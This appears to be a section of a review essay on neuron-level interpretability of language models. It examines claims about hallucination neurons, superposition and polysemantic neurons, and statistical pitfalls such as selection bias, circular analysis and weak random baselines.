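Cavus and colleagues say that their detection results exceed Gao's, but the two sets of results are measured differently. They compare gaps of 0.311, 0.474 and 0.128 on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open with Gao's gaps of 0.149, 0.150 and 0.110. The Cavus gaps are AUROC minus 0.5, the score for guessing, while Gao's are the accuracy of selected neurons minus the accuracy of random ones. On TriviaQA, Gao's gap is 76.9% − 62.0%, or 14.9 points. Measured against guessing, it would be 26.9 points, though still in accuracy rather than AUROC.

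They also attribute the original gaps to a different model family, although the three figures match those for Gemma-3-4B, the model they tested. On TriviaQA, the fairest comparison available, their probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on hallucinated and on correct answers) of 71.2%, somewhat below Gao's 76.9%. This confirms that detection works.

The two studies also labelled hallucinations differently. Gao and colleagues excluded questions on which the model admitted ignorance. Cavus and colleagues counted an explicit refusal as incorrect and labelled a question "hallucinated" if none of the ten replies was correct. A question that the model answered with "I don't know" ten times would therefore count as hallucinated, and part of a probe's score could come from detecting refusals.

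### Changing the neurons to reduce errors

In Cavus's experiment, suppressing the selected neurons reduced accuracy. If those neurons caused a model to make things up, suppressing them should have raised accuracy, or at least not reduced it.

| Accuracy | Unchanged | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
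| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues took the drops in accuracy as confirmation that the selected neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random ones. But their significance test compared suppression with the unchanged model, not the selected neurons with random ones. In Gemma, intervening on random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, compared with 2.4 points for the selected neurons, a difference of five questions in a set of 500. In MedGemma, intervening on random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as suppressing the selected ones, and in the opposite direction.

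The fall in accuracy is consistent with Gao's account of compliance, though it is odd for neurons associated with error. If suppressing the neurons makes a model decline more questions, the model would hallucinate less, but it would also lose points on questions it would have guessed correctly. Hallucinations and accuracy would then fall together. To test this, researchers would need to count refusals separately from wrong answers, because accuracy scores both as zero.

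This explanation works less well when the model has to choose from fixed options. Vaddi and Vaddi suppressed the selected neurons in three models, mostly on such tasks, and the error rate changed by only 0.19 percentage points. Tripling the activations had no significant effect either. Vankadaru and colleagues intervened on selected neurons in 16 combinations of model and medical dataset and found no significant advantage over their controls in any of them, although some of the test sets contained too few errors to reveal one. They concluded that the signal can be read but can't be used to control the answers, at least by changing neurons in a single layer.

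Gao and colleagues had warned that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons is not enough to control hallucination while keeping a model useful. Their way of choosing the penalty may contribute to the weak effects, because it favored sets of neurons that could be suppressed without hurting performance on trivia. This can't explain Vaddi and Vaddi's result, since they chose the penalty by AUROC alone.

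The main exception is Chen and colleagues' study of invented references. They replaced the plain L1 penalty with an elastic net, which combines L1 and L2 and so can keep both of two similar neurons. They also added stability selection, which favours neurons that recur when the search is repeated. Suppressing the neurons they found made the references more accurate, amplifying them made the references worse, and suppressing random neurons brought no such improvement. The gains varied between fields, and the intervention was tested on one model. Still, this result fits the original hope of reducing hallucination better than the compliance tests do, because the intervention improved the accuracy of details that the model would otherwise have invented.

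## Why one neuron often responds to many things

In most of these six cases, neurons that tracked one concept also affected something else. Suppressing one model's truth neurons cut its score on a general knowledge test almost to chance. About three-quarters of the neurons that safety training changed most also turned up in a search for helpfulness neurons. One explanation is that such neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

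The main theory of why polysemantic neurons form is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that overlaps with others. Part of the argument, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, is that if there are more concepts than neurons, the concepts can't each have their own neuron, so some neurons must respond to more than one.

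### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to store three concepts, A, B and C. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is what a concept adds to neuron 1's activation, and the second is what it adds to neuron 2's. If a text contains two concepts, their contributions add up. (The example allows negative activations, which occur in gated layers but not in layers that replace every negative number with zero.) To read a concept, a later layer multiplies the two activations, a₁ and a₂, by the corresponding numbers in the concept's direction and adds the results. For B, the result is −0.5a₁ + 0.87a₂.

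| Concepts in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading along B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | 1 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
| B and C | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Neuron 1 easily passes for an "A neuron". Its activation is at least 0.5 in every row with A and never above 0 in the others, so a cut-off of 0.25 detects A perfectly. Suppressing the neuron changes A's pattern from (1, 0) to (0, 0), which is the pattern for a text with no concepts. The neuron therefore detects A, and it both influences and is necessary for whatever depends on A.

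But suppressing neuron 1 also weakens B and C. B's pattern becomes (0, 0.87), and its reading falls from 1 to 0.87 × 0.87, or about 0.75. C's reading falls by the same amount. If a later layer responds to B only when the reading is above 0.8, that response disappears too. Researchers who measured only behaviour related to A would miss these effects.

The reading along B's direction detects B without error, because it is at least 0.5 in every row with B and at most 0 in the others. Neither neuron works as well. Neuron 1 has the same activation for B as for C. Neuron 2 has an activation of 0.87 for B alone, but its activation is 0 when B and C occur together, the same as when neither is present.

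When all three concepts occur together, their contributions cancel and the layer looks the same as when none are present. The arrangement works well only if such combinations are rare.

### Why rare concepts share neurons

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, used small artificial networks to work out when this cost is worth paying. Their simplest network squeezes a list of concept values x into a shorter list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original:

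x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction of one concept, b is a list of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If exactly one concept is present, with a value of 1, and all the concepts are equally important, the total error over all such inputs is

L₁ = Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more concepts. Elhage and colleagues call this the feature benefit. The second sum measures interference, where the presence of concept i makes concept j seem present too. In the example with A, B and C, every direction has length 1 and every pair has a dot product of −0.5. With b at zero, ReLU turns each −0.5 into 0, so the network perfectly reconstructs any concept that appears alone. Without ReLU, each pair would add to the error, and storing more concepts than there are dimensions would never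 be worthwhile.

Interference therefore matters only when several concepts occur together. Suppose each of the three is present independently with probability p. When two are present, the network reconstructs each as 0.5 instead of 1, for a total squared error of 0.5. When all three are present, it reconstructs them all as 0, for an error of 3. The average error from sharing is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + 3p³ = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

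The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each and leave out C. The best constant guess for C is p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p). If each concept occurs in 1% of texts, leaving out C produces about 65 times as much error as sharing. If each occurs in half of all texts, sharing produces more than twice as much error as leaving out C. The two options produce equal error at p = 1/3.

The trained networks behaved in much the same way. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two dimensions for five concepts of differing importance, it stored only the two most important ones if the concepts were common. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the concepts in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

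In another experiment, ReLU also acted on each neuron of the middle layer, as it does in a feed-forward layer. With ten concepts and five neurons, each neuron had a single meaning when concepts were present at least half the time. When concepts were present 5% to 8% of the time, all five neurons were polysemantic. At frequencies in between, the same network contained both kinds of neuron, and the most important concepts tended to keep their own neurons.

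Larger layers have much more room for concepts to share neurons. A layer with n neurons can have at most n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. Each pair of concepts can then interfere far less than A, B and C do.

Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear which of these results would carry over to real networks. Their concepts were independent random numbers in most experiments, whereas real concepts often occur together. But many neurons in a larger toy network resembled those in real networks, with one main concept that produced nearly all their highest activations and other concepts that produced weaker ones. A researcher who inspects only the texts with the highest activations would see the main concept and miss the rest.

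### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that a neuron's apparent meaning could change with the dataset. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and listed the ten sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. Those from novels described characters taking things out, such as a business card from a pocket.

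Pairs of annotators judged such lists without knowing whether the sentences were a neuron's top ten or a random selection. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the 25 neuron lists and 14% of the 29 random lists. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

However, the annotators also found patterns in 82% of 33 lists for random directions, so studying directions instead of single neurons doesn't prevent the illusion. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed the illusion partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are then likely to resemble each other, and each dataset covers a different region of BERT's space. Their "neurons" were coordinates of BERT's final output for a sentence, not feed-forward neurons, so the study is better evidence about the danger of using one dataset than about superposition.

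### Shared and clean neurons in the same models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues trained probes to detect more than 100 properties of text from the feed-forward neurons of seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each probe could use only a limited number of neurons, sometimes just one. This method, called sparse probing, shows how much each extra neuron improves a probe.

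The clearest examples of neurons that respond to many things involve phrases. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that were active for a phrase such as "social security" but not for either word in other phrases. For each of 21 phrases, they found neurons that seemed to detect it almost perfectly in the probing data. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a search of ten billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe", so even someone who read the top examples carefully would have missed both phrases.

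Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" and to many other things, but the sum of their activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from everything else the researchers observed. Two-word phrases are well suited to sharing neurons because only one can end at any point in a text, so two of them never need to be represented by the same neurons at the same time.

The models also contained neurons that seemed to respond to only one thing. Some were active almost only in French text, and one was active for the word "return" only in code written in Go. Suppressing such neurons made the model worse at predicting the kind of text they responded to and barely affected its predictions of other text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, suppressing one French neuron raised the prediction error on French text by 8%. In the largest, with about 524,000 neurons,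 the increase was only 0.2%. So a neuron can be specific to a language without being very important for predicting it, at least in a larger model.

Gurnee and colleagues stressed that proving a neuron has a single meaning is extremely difficult, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample. The French neuron was sometimes active for French names in text in other languages. Another neuron accurately detected the titles of scientific papers, with an F1 score above 0.95 on the probing data, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest came from section headings, which the probing data barely covered.

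A probe can also need several neurons when there is no superposition. If a model has separate neurons for different sports, a probe for "athlete" will work better with many of them than with one, even if each neuron has a single meaning. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons roughly like these, although the apparent hockey neuron turned out to respond to Canada.

### Written explanations that failed

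Also in 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to write short explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted each neuron's activations from its explanation, and the explanation's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Only about 0.6% of neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these explanations in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*.

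Even these neurons matched their explanations poorly. They were active for 64% of the texts containing something that fitted their explanations, and 50% of the texts that activated them fitted the explanations. For example, a neuron said to respond to days of the week did not respond to "Thursday" in one sentence. The original score could be high despite such errors because it used only ten texts, five of which were among those that activated the neuron most.

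Huang and colleagues then tested whether the model used these neurons to represent the concept. In their example, they record the activation of a neuron that supposedly represents years on "The year after 2000 is", then insert it while the model completes "The year after 2023 is". If the model relies on that neuron for the year, its answer should change from 2024 to 2001. The actual tasks involved numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. The researchers changed growing shares of the neurons in a layer, starting with those whose explanations best matched the concept. On most tasks, this worked no better than changing random neurons. Neurons with explanations about numbers did somewhat better.

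Part of the failure comes from the explanations rather than the neurons. When Huang and colleagues instead chose neurons by how closely their activations followed the concept in the test inputs, the effects were much larger. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen this way, which is still hundreds of neurons, accounted for 80% of the effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected.

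### Neurons that do specialise

Some neurons pass strict tests of selectivity. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for token detectors in models with up to 66 billion parameters. A neuron qualified if it was active at least 95% of the time when one of at most five tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, most of them for variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. Other neurons responded to a token's position in the text, regardless of content.

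Voita and colleagues proposed that early layers can dedicate neurons to single patterns because they handle a limited number of simple ones, while later layers handle concepts, which are far more numerous. This seems to conflict with the 2023 work on sparse probing, which found the strongest signs of superposition in early layers because there are so many possible phrases. Both can be right if common words get their own neurons and rarer phrases share the others. The two teams also studied different families of models.

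Many neurons in the early layers of the largest model were never active on the test data, including more than 70% of those in some layers. This is harder to reconcile with superposition, since it is odd for so many neurons to be inactive if concepts share them because there are too few. Voita and colleagues noted that these neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in their 20 million tokens of text.

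Stability across training runs is another sign that some neurons have a definite role. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five versions of the same model that differed only in their random seed. For each neuron in one version, they searched the others for the neuron whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

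In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met this standard, or just over 1%, compared with about 4% in the small version. Many of these universal neurons were easy to interpret. Some responded to a particular word, the previous token, position or a topic. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responded most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens beginning with it. Gurnee and colleagues nonetheless concluded that individual neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of a network's behaviour, because so few recur.

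Finding the same neuron in several models doesn't prove that it has a single meaning. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, which concepts shared a neuron depended partly on which ones tended to occur together or exclude each other. Two models trained on the same text could therefore develop the same *polysemantic* neuron. The 0.5 threshold is also arbitrary, as the 2024 study acknowledges.

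In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five small models through training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% to 5.7%, and over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage remained so at the next. Suppressing them changed the models' predictions substantially, while suppressing all the other neurons reportedly changed little. That would be remarkable, because the others make up about 95% of the feed-forward neurons, so the comparison needs repeating before readers rely on it much.

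### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Superposition makes polysemantic neurons unavoidable, but they can also form when there are enough neurons for every concept. Suppose two neurons store only two concepts, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so a later layer can read each concept without interference from the other. But both neurons respond to both concepts, so suppressing either neuron damages both concepts.

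*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* notes that this kind of mixing is expected in the residual stream, where nothing pushes a concept to line up with a single coordinate. This mixing could explain BERT's neuron 221 without superposition. In feed-forward layers, the function f acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align concepts with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

A neuron can also become polysemantic by chance. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical analysis by Lecomte and colleagues, which showed that random starting weights can cause one neuron to represent several concepts even when there are more neurons than concepts.

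Sometimes the meanings only look unrelated. Geva and colleagues' neuron for "press" may have responded to the word in all its senses. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine models. The activations for one word used in two senses, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money, were more alike than those for two different words with the same meaning. After correcting for this in GPT-2, a standard measure labelled 6.5% fewer neurons polysemantic in one layer, and 10.4% fewer on average across layers. Ait Hou and Hwa consider these figures lower bounds because the correction covered only the 50 strongest word-detecting neurons for each word.

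Because rotation alone can make neurons polysemantic, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by whether concepts' directions overlap and a later computation can still read them, not by what single neurons respond to. An engineer repairing a model can work with directions to change one concept without affecting another if the two are merely rotated, as in the example with 0.71. If their directions overlap, changing one always disturbs the other to some degree.

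### Which revisions this explains

Shared neurons best explain failures of specificity. When Chen and colleagues erased all the neurons they had found for any wording of a fact, perplexity on ordinary text doubled, as one would expect if those neurons also served other purposes. Sharing can also explain why a detector fails on new data. If a neuron responds to both invented names and something unrelated, it will detect hallucinations well in data without the unrelated thing but give false alarms in data that contains it.

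The theory of superposition also predicts that a concept is more likely to have its own neuron if it matters in much of the training data. Sentiment matters in nearly every product review, so a model trained on reviews gains a lot by keeping it separate, while a single fact matters in very few sentences and should share neurons with other concepts. The evidence fits this prediction, since the sentiment neuron has held up much better as a detector than knowledge neurons have as the place where a fact is stored. The comparison is loose, though, because the sentiment neuron came from a recurrent network and the knowledge neurons from transformers.

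The example with three concepts doesn't explain redundancy. Deleting neuron 1 in that example removes A completely, whereas deleting the sentiment neuron from a classifier's inputs barely affected the classifier's accuracy. Superposition allows for this if the direction for sentiment is spread across many neurons. But copies of a neuron with a single meaning would have the same effect, and the 2024 study of universal neurons found many near-duplicates.

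If the main problem is that concepts share neurons, a direction in the model's activations should represent a concept better than a single neuron does. This seems to be true of sentiment in transformers, since removing the sentiment direction eliminated most of a model's ability to classify reviews. It is much less clear for truth, because directions found on one task often failed on others.

Superposition also doesn't explain why a fact's neurons change with the wording of the question. In the example, B has the same direction in every text, so the same neurons should matter however someone asks about it. Explaining the change would require a further assumption, either that the model represents different wordings as different concepts or that attention brings in different neurons. Superposition doesn't explain why some truth neurons may only help the model answer with a letter, or why a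 probe with an L1 penalty picks different hallucination neurons from slightly different data, because both could happen even if every neuron had only one meaning.

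## How selection and weak comparisons inflate the claims

Some of the revisions stem from how researchers search for neurons and what they compare the selected ones with, and have little to do with how a model stores concepts. A search through hundreds of thousands of neurons always returns a top scorer, even if no neuron has any connection to the concept, and that neuron usually scores higher on the data used to select it than on new data.

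### The best of 348,160 neurons

Gemma-3-4B, one of the models in the work on hallucination neurons, has 348,160 feed-forward neurons. Suppose that none of them is related to some concept, that their activations are independent, and that a researcher computes each neuron's correlation with the concept over n labelled texts. Each correlation has a standard error of about 1/√n, and the probability that it falls more than 4.75 standard errors from zero, in either direction, is about two in a million. Across 348,160 neurons, the expected number of such correlations is about 0.7, so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.7), or about one half. The strongest chance correlation is therefore typically about 4.75/√n.

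The highest correlation that an irrelevant neuron would reach by chance is about 0.11 with 2,000 texts and a little under 0.5 with 100. If a neuron is on for half of the texts and off for the rest, and half of the texts contain the concept, a correlation of r means that the neuron matches the label in (1 + r)/2 of the texts. The best-matching irrelevant neuron would therefore match about 55% of the labels with 2,000 texts and nearly three-quarters with 100.

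Combinations of variables can fit by chance even better than single variables. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) worked out how strong such chance correlations get. In their opening example, a regression with an L1 penalty chose 25 out of 47,292 measurements of gene activity in 90 people, and together the 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the activity of another gene. By a rough calculation, though, the best combination of 25 irrelevant measurements would usually correlate even more strongly with so few people. Likewise, a sparse probe's fit to its training examples means less when it has more neurons to choose from and fewer examples.

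Real neurons are not independent, and those with similar activations offer fewer separate chances of a lucky match. *Testing for clustering at many ranges inflates family-wise error rate (FWE)* makes this point about spatial data, where tests at neighbouring distances tend to agree and so produce fewer false alarms than independent tests would. The effect on the strongest chance correlation can be small. If the 348,160 neurons behaved like 10,000 independent ones, it would fall from 4.75 to about 4.0 standard errors. Fan and colleagues also simulated 1,000 irrelevant variables, half of which had correlations of 0.8 with each other, and found that this dependence did not greatly change the strongest chance correlations.

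Strong correlations between features also make false findings occur together. *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations* describes tests on about 610,000 simulated and real datasets of chemical marks on DNA, none of which contained a true effect. After a standard correction for multiple tests, more than 95% of the datasets produced no findings, but some of the others produced false findings for as many as 20% of all the features. A long list of selected neurons is therefore not much better evidence than a short one if the neurons are near-copies of each other.

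Chance can't explain the best results for sentiment and skill neurons, which come from thousands of texts, but it is more likely to produce false matches when there are few examples. With five examples, a neuron that switched on or off at random would have a one in 16 chance of matching either all the labels or all their opposites. If every neuron in Gemma-3-4B behaved this way, more than 20,000 would match. The 2026 search for "good" and "bad" neurons used only five examples per task, so its 100 separate test questions were essential for checking that its results weren't due to chance.

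### Using the same data twice

Circular analysis, or "double dipping", means selecting something because of how it looks in a dataset and then using the same data as evidence for it. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives an example from neuroscience. Researchers find that a treatment has no overall effect on a population of brain cells. They then split the cells by their activity before the treatment, and find that the quiet ones became more active. But some of those cells were quiet only by chance in the first recording, and would have returned to their usual level without any treatment.

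In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) measured how much selection can inflate results in language models. For the neurons that best picked out a concept, they computed d′, the difference between average activation with and without the concept, in standard deviations. In a representative model, d′ was about 6 on the data used for selection and about 2 on new data. If activations follow a bell curve, a cut-off halfway between the two averages correctly identifies whether the concept is present 99.9% of the time when d′ is 6, and 84% of the time when it is 2. Several concepts did worse on new data than the pseudo-concepts they used as a baseline.

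Not all of the original studies of the six claims tested neurons on different data from the data used to select them. The truth-neuron study kept separate questions for its significance tests, while the skill-neuron study ranked and scored single neurons on the same texts. Separate data only guard against neurons that scored well by luck. A neuron that merely helps a model write the letter A or B will do so on new questions too, so it can still be mistaken for one that encodes a concept.

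Researchers can also reuse data when they choose the settings of an analysis. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers alternate between looking at the data and running tests until they lose track of which came first. One early paper in that field reports choosing its time windows after inspecting the recorded signals. If each of 20 settings had an independent 5% chance of producing a false result, at least one would do so 64% of the time. Real settings overlap, so the true figure is lower. In the work on knowledge neurons, researchers adjusted a filter until it returned the number of neurons they wanted, and in the work on truth neurons, they adjusted one until suppression had a noticeable effect.

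Tuning does no harm if the test uses material not used for tuning, and it can make a result more stable. Wu and colleagues had to choose the layer and strength at which to add a concept's direction to a model's activations. With the same settings for all five Qwen3 models, the share of concepts that passed their tests ranged from 25% to 88% across models. When they instead chose the settings using some concepts and tested them on others, the share ranged from 71% to 100%.

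### A number code that came from the ranking

The rule for ranking neurons can determine what kind of neuron a search finds, even if researchers test the top-ranked neurons on new data. The clearest example also comes from Wu and colleagues' August 2026 audit of 17 models from five families, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model sentences such as "The number is 17", using the numbers from 1 to 40, and recorded the activations of its feed-forward neurons. In every model, the best neuron's activation correlated with the number on held-out examples, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.98 across models.

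When the researchers ranked neurons by this correlation, all the top ones were monotonic, meaning their activation rose or fell steadily as the number increased. Many number cells in animal brains have a bell-shaped response, which peaks at one number and falls off on either side. Language models therefore seemed to use a different code. Theory also supported this idea, since Wu and colleagues showed that in a simplified model, a monotonic code is the best way to tell common numbers apart.

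But the ranking could not have found a bell-shaped code, because a neuron whose activation peaks midway between 1 and 40 and falls off equally on both sides has zero correlation with the number. When Wu and colleagues ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve fitted them, they found hundreds to thousands of bell-shaped neurons in every model. These neurons were common among the top 30 in Llama, Phi and Mistral models, but rare or absent among the top 30 in Qwen models.

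The new ranking also favors some response shapes over others, although Wu and colleagues call it "shape-agnostic". For example, a quadratic curve is a poor fit for a neuron that is active only for the number 7. The proportions of the two kinds of neuron also depend on where the researchers drew the line between them. The claim that models represent the size of numbers held up better than the claim about shape. In Llama, Phi and Mistral models, neurons with bell-shaped responses had correlations of 0.59 to 0.70 between their responses to digits and their responses to number words such as "seventeen", compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random neurons.

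In another of the audit's experiments, whether Chinese was easier to locate than English also depended on how the researchers measured a neuron's importance. They looked for neurons specific to each language, first ranking them by their estimated effect on the model's predictions. Suppressing the Chinese neurons hurt the model's Chinese significantly more than its English in all 17 models, but suppressing the English neurons hurt English significantly more in only five. When the researchers ranked neurons by activation instead, suppressing either set hurt its own language significantly more in seven of nine models.

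### Judging a neuron by its strongest examples

Researchers often name a neuron after reading the texts that activate it most. Suppose a neuron is active for 100 texts in a large collection, and all 100 are complaints. The name "complaint neuron" would fit every one of them, even if the collection contains 900 other complaints for which the neuron is inactive. Perhaps it responds only to complaints about hotels. Reading the strongest examples can't reveal this, because they include none of the complaints that leave the neuron inactive.

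*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested whether 18 ways of scoring a neuron's description give lower scores to descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. Each test started with the correct labels for a concept. One removed half of them at random, which makes the description too narrow. The other added random labels until there were twice as many, which makes it too broad. To pass, a measure had to give a lower score in both cases for more than 90% of neurons, in real image and language models as well as in simulations with ideal neurons.

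For 98.7% of real neurons, a description that was too narrow fit a smaller share of the neuron's strongest examples. A description that was too broad didn't lower that share for any neuron, and couldn't have, because it only adds labels to other inputs. Five measures passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve.

Tests that mixed the examples that activated a neuron most strongly with random ones, as OpenAI had done to score GPT-4's descriptions of neurons, still often missed descriptions that were too broad. In Oikarinen's version, with 25 examples of each kind, correlation detected an overly broad description for only about 60% of neurons, compared with 99.9% when the examples were an ordinary random sample.

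AUROC, the main measure in several studies of hallucination neurons, also failed the test for broad descriptions. This does not invalidate those studies, because the failures came from rare concepts. For concepts present in more than 10% of inputs, every measure except the share of strongest examples passed the simulated version of the test. But the failure matters for monitoring a model that seldom hallucinates. If 1% of 10,000 answers are hallucinations, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other answers produces 80 correct alarms and 1,980 false ones.

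Errors in real descriptions may not be random, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test for broad descriptions using real broader categories instead of random extra labels, and got nearly identical results. They stress that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient for a good measure.

### The appeal of a named neuron

Selective publication may inflate the claims further, but this is conjecture, unlike the effects of sample size and ranking. Researchers may be more likely to write up a search that finds a truth neuron than one that finds nothing. If ten teams look for a concept neuron and only the two that succeed publish, the method will seem far more reliable than it is. To measure this effect, someone would need to count the unpublished searches.

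Some evidence suggests that the idea of a single meaningful neuron is attractive. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) name the sentiment neuron as an example of a finding that influenced many later studies. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns against "the intuitive appeal of focusing on single neuron properties". A name like "truth neuron" probably adds to the appeal because it is easier to remember than "one of 37 neurons whose suppression lowers accuracy on a two-option test", though it also implies much more.

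However, researchers also publish unfavourable results, such as the challenges to knowledge neurons and hallucination neurons, so any preference for positive findings is far from absolute.

### Selective neurons that were not important

Suppose a neuron really does respond to one concept, on new data and by a sound measure. It is natural to expect the network to depend on it. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this expectation in three networks that classify images. They measured each unit's selectivity as

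selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest)/(μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit with averages of 3 and 1 has a selectivity of 0.5, and a unit that is active for only one class has a selectivity of 1.

Morcos and colleagues then suppressed the units one at a time and measured the damage to the network's performance. In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, so selectivity barely predicted damage. In a network trained on small colour photographs it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, mostly in the early layers. In the largest network, suppressing highly selective units was no more harmful than suppressing unselective ones. The researchers concluded that studying highly selective units could be misleading,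 but noted that they had measured selectivity for whole classes and that the result might not hold for other features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied three months later that averaging accuracy across classes had hidden the effect. They confirmed that suppressing one unit barely changes overall accuracy. In a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. Even a loss of 23 percentage points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. More than half of the units in the network's last convolutional layer caused a drop of over 10% in at least one class, and more selective units tended to cause larger drops in individual classes.

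Chance will make the largest of 365 drops look impressive. With 200 test images per class, if suppressing a unit randomly changed the outcome for 5% of images, the worst-affected class would typically lose about 5 points. The bed unit's effect was much larger, and noise would be unlikely to affect hostels and bedrooms most.

Leavitt and Morcos then argued that suppressing single units can't settle the matter. If several units carry the same information, removing one does little, however important the information is. And suppression shows only how a finished network reacts to losing a unit it was trained with. They instead changed the training itself, by minimising

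loss = classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. Each setting was trained with 20 different random seeds. In one network, cutting average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 did not reduce accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about 2%. In another, reducing selectivity raised accuracy by more than 2%. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network.

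These experiments show that a network can learn to classify images with few selective units. But training with the extra term produces a different network, so an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning early in training.

Leavitt and Morcos pointed to two findings about language models that seemed hard to reconcile. In one study, removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones. In another, removing the sentiment neuron had mixed effects. The results may differ partly because the second experiment removed the neuron only from the inputs to a separate classifier.

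### Six comparisons, from easy to hard

A neuron's effect means little unless it is compared with the effects of other neurons. A neuron chosen at random is the easiest comparison to beat, because most neurons contribute little to any particular answer and a selected neuron will nearly always do better. Beating it does rule out the possibility that any neuron would have worked as well.

Comparing selected neurons with random ones is a stricter test when the random neurons come from the same layers and are similarly active. Some layers affect the output more than others, and suppressing an inactive neuron changes nothing. If half of a model's neurons are inactive on the test texts, suppressing 100 random neurons removes only about 50 contributions, while suppressing 100 selected ones may remove 100. Matching on layer and activity therefore rules out the explanation that the selected neurons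 had a larger effect only because they were more active or in a more influential layer.

Testing a claim about a set of neurons requires random sets of the same size for comparison. Comparing sets of different sizes can mislead, as when groups of 100 random units outperformed the single sentiment neuron. One random set is not enough, because effects vary from one random set to another. If the selected set has a larger effect than each of 20 random sets, the p-value is 1/21, just under 5%. With only four random sets, the p-value can't fall below 20%.

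Comparing a single neuron with a probe trained on every neuron in the layer shows how much of the layer's information about the concept the single neuron misses. Researchers can also train a probe on every neuron except that one, as in the retest of the sentiment neuron, to see whether it carries anything the others lack.

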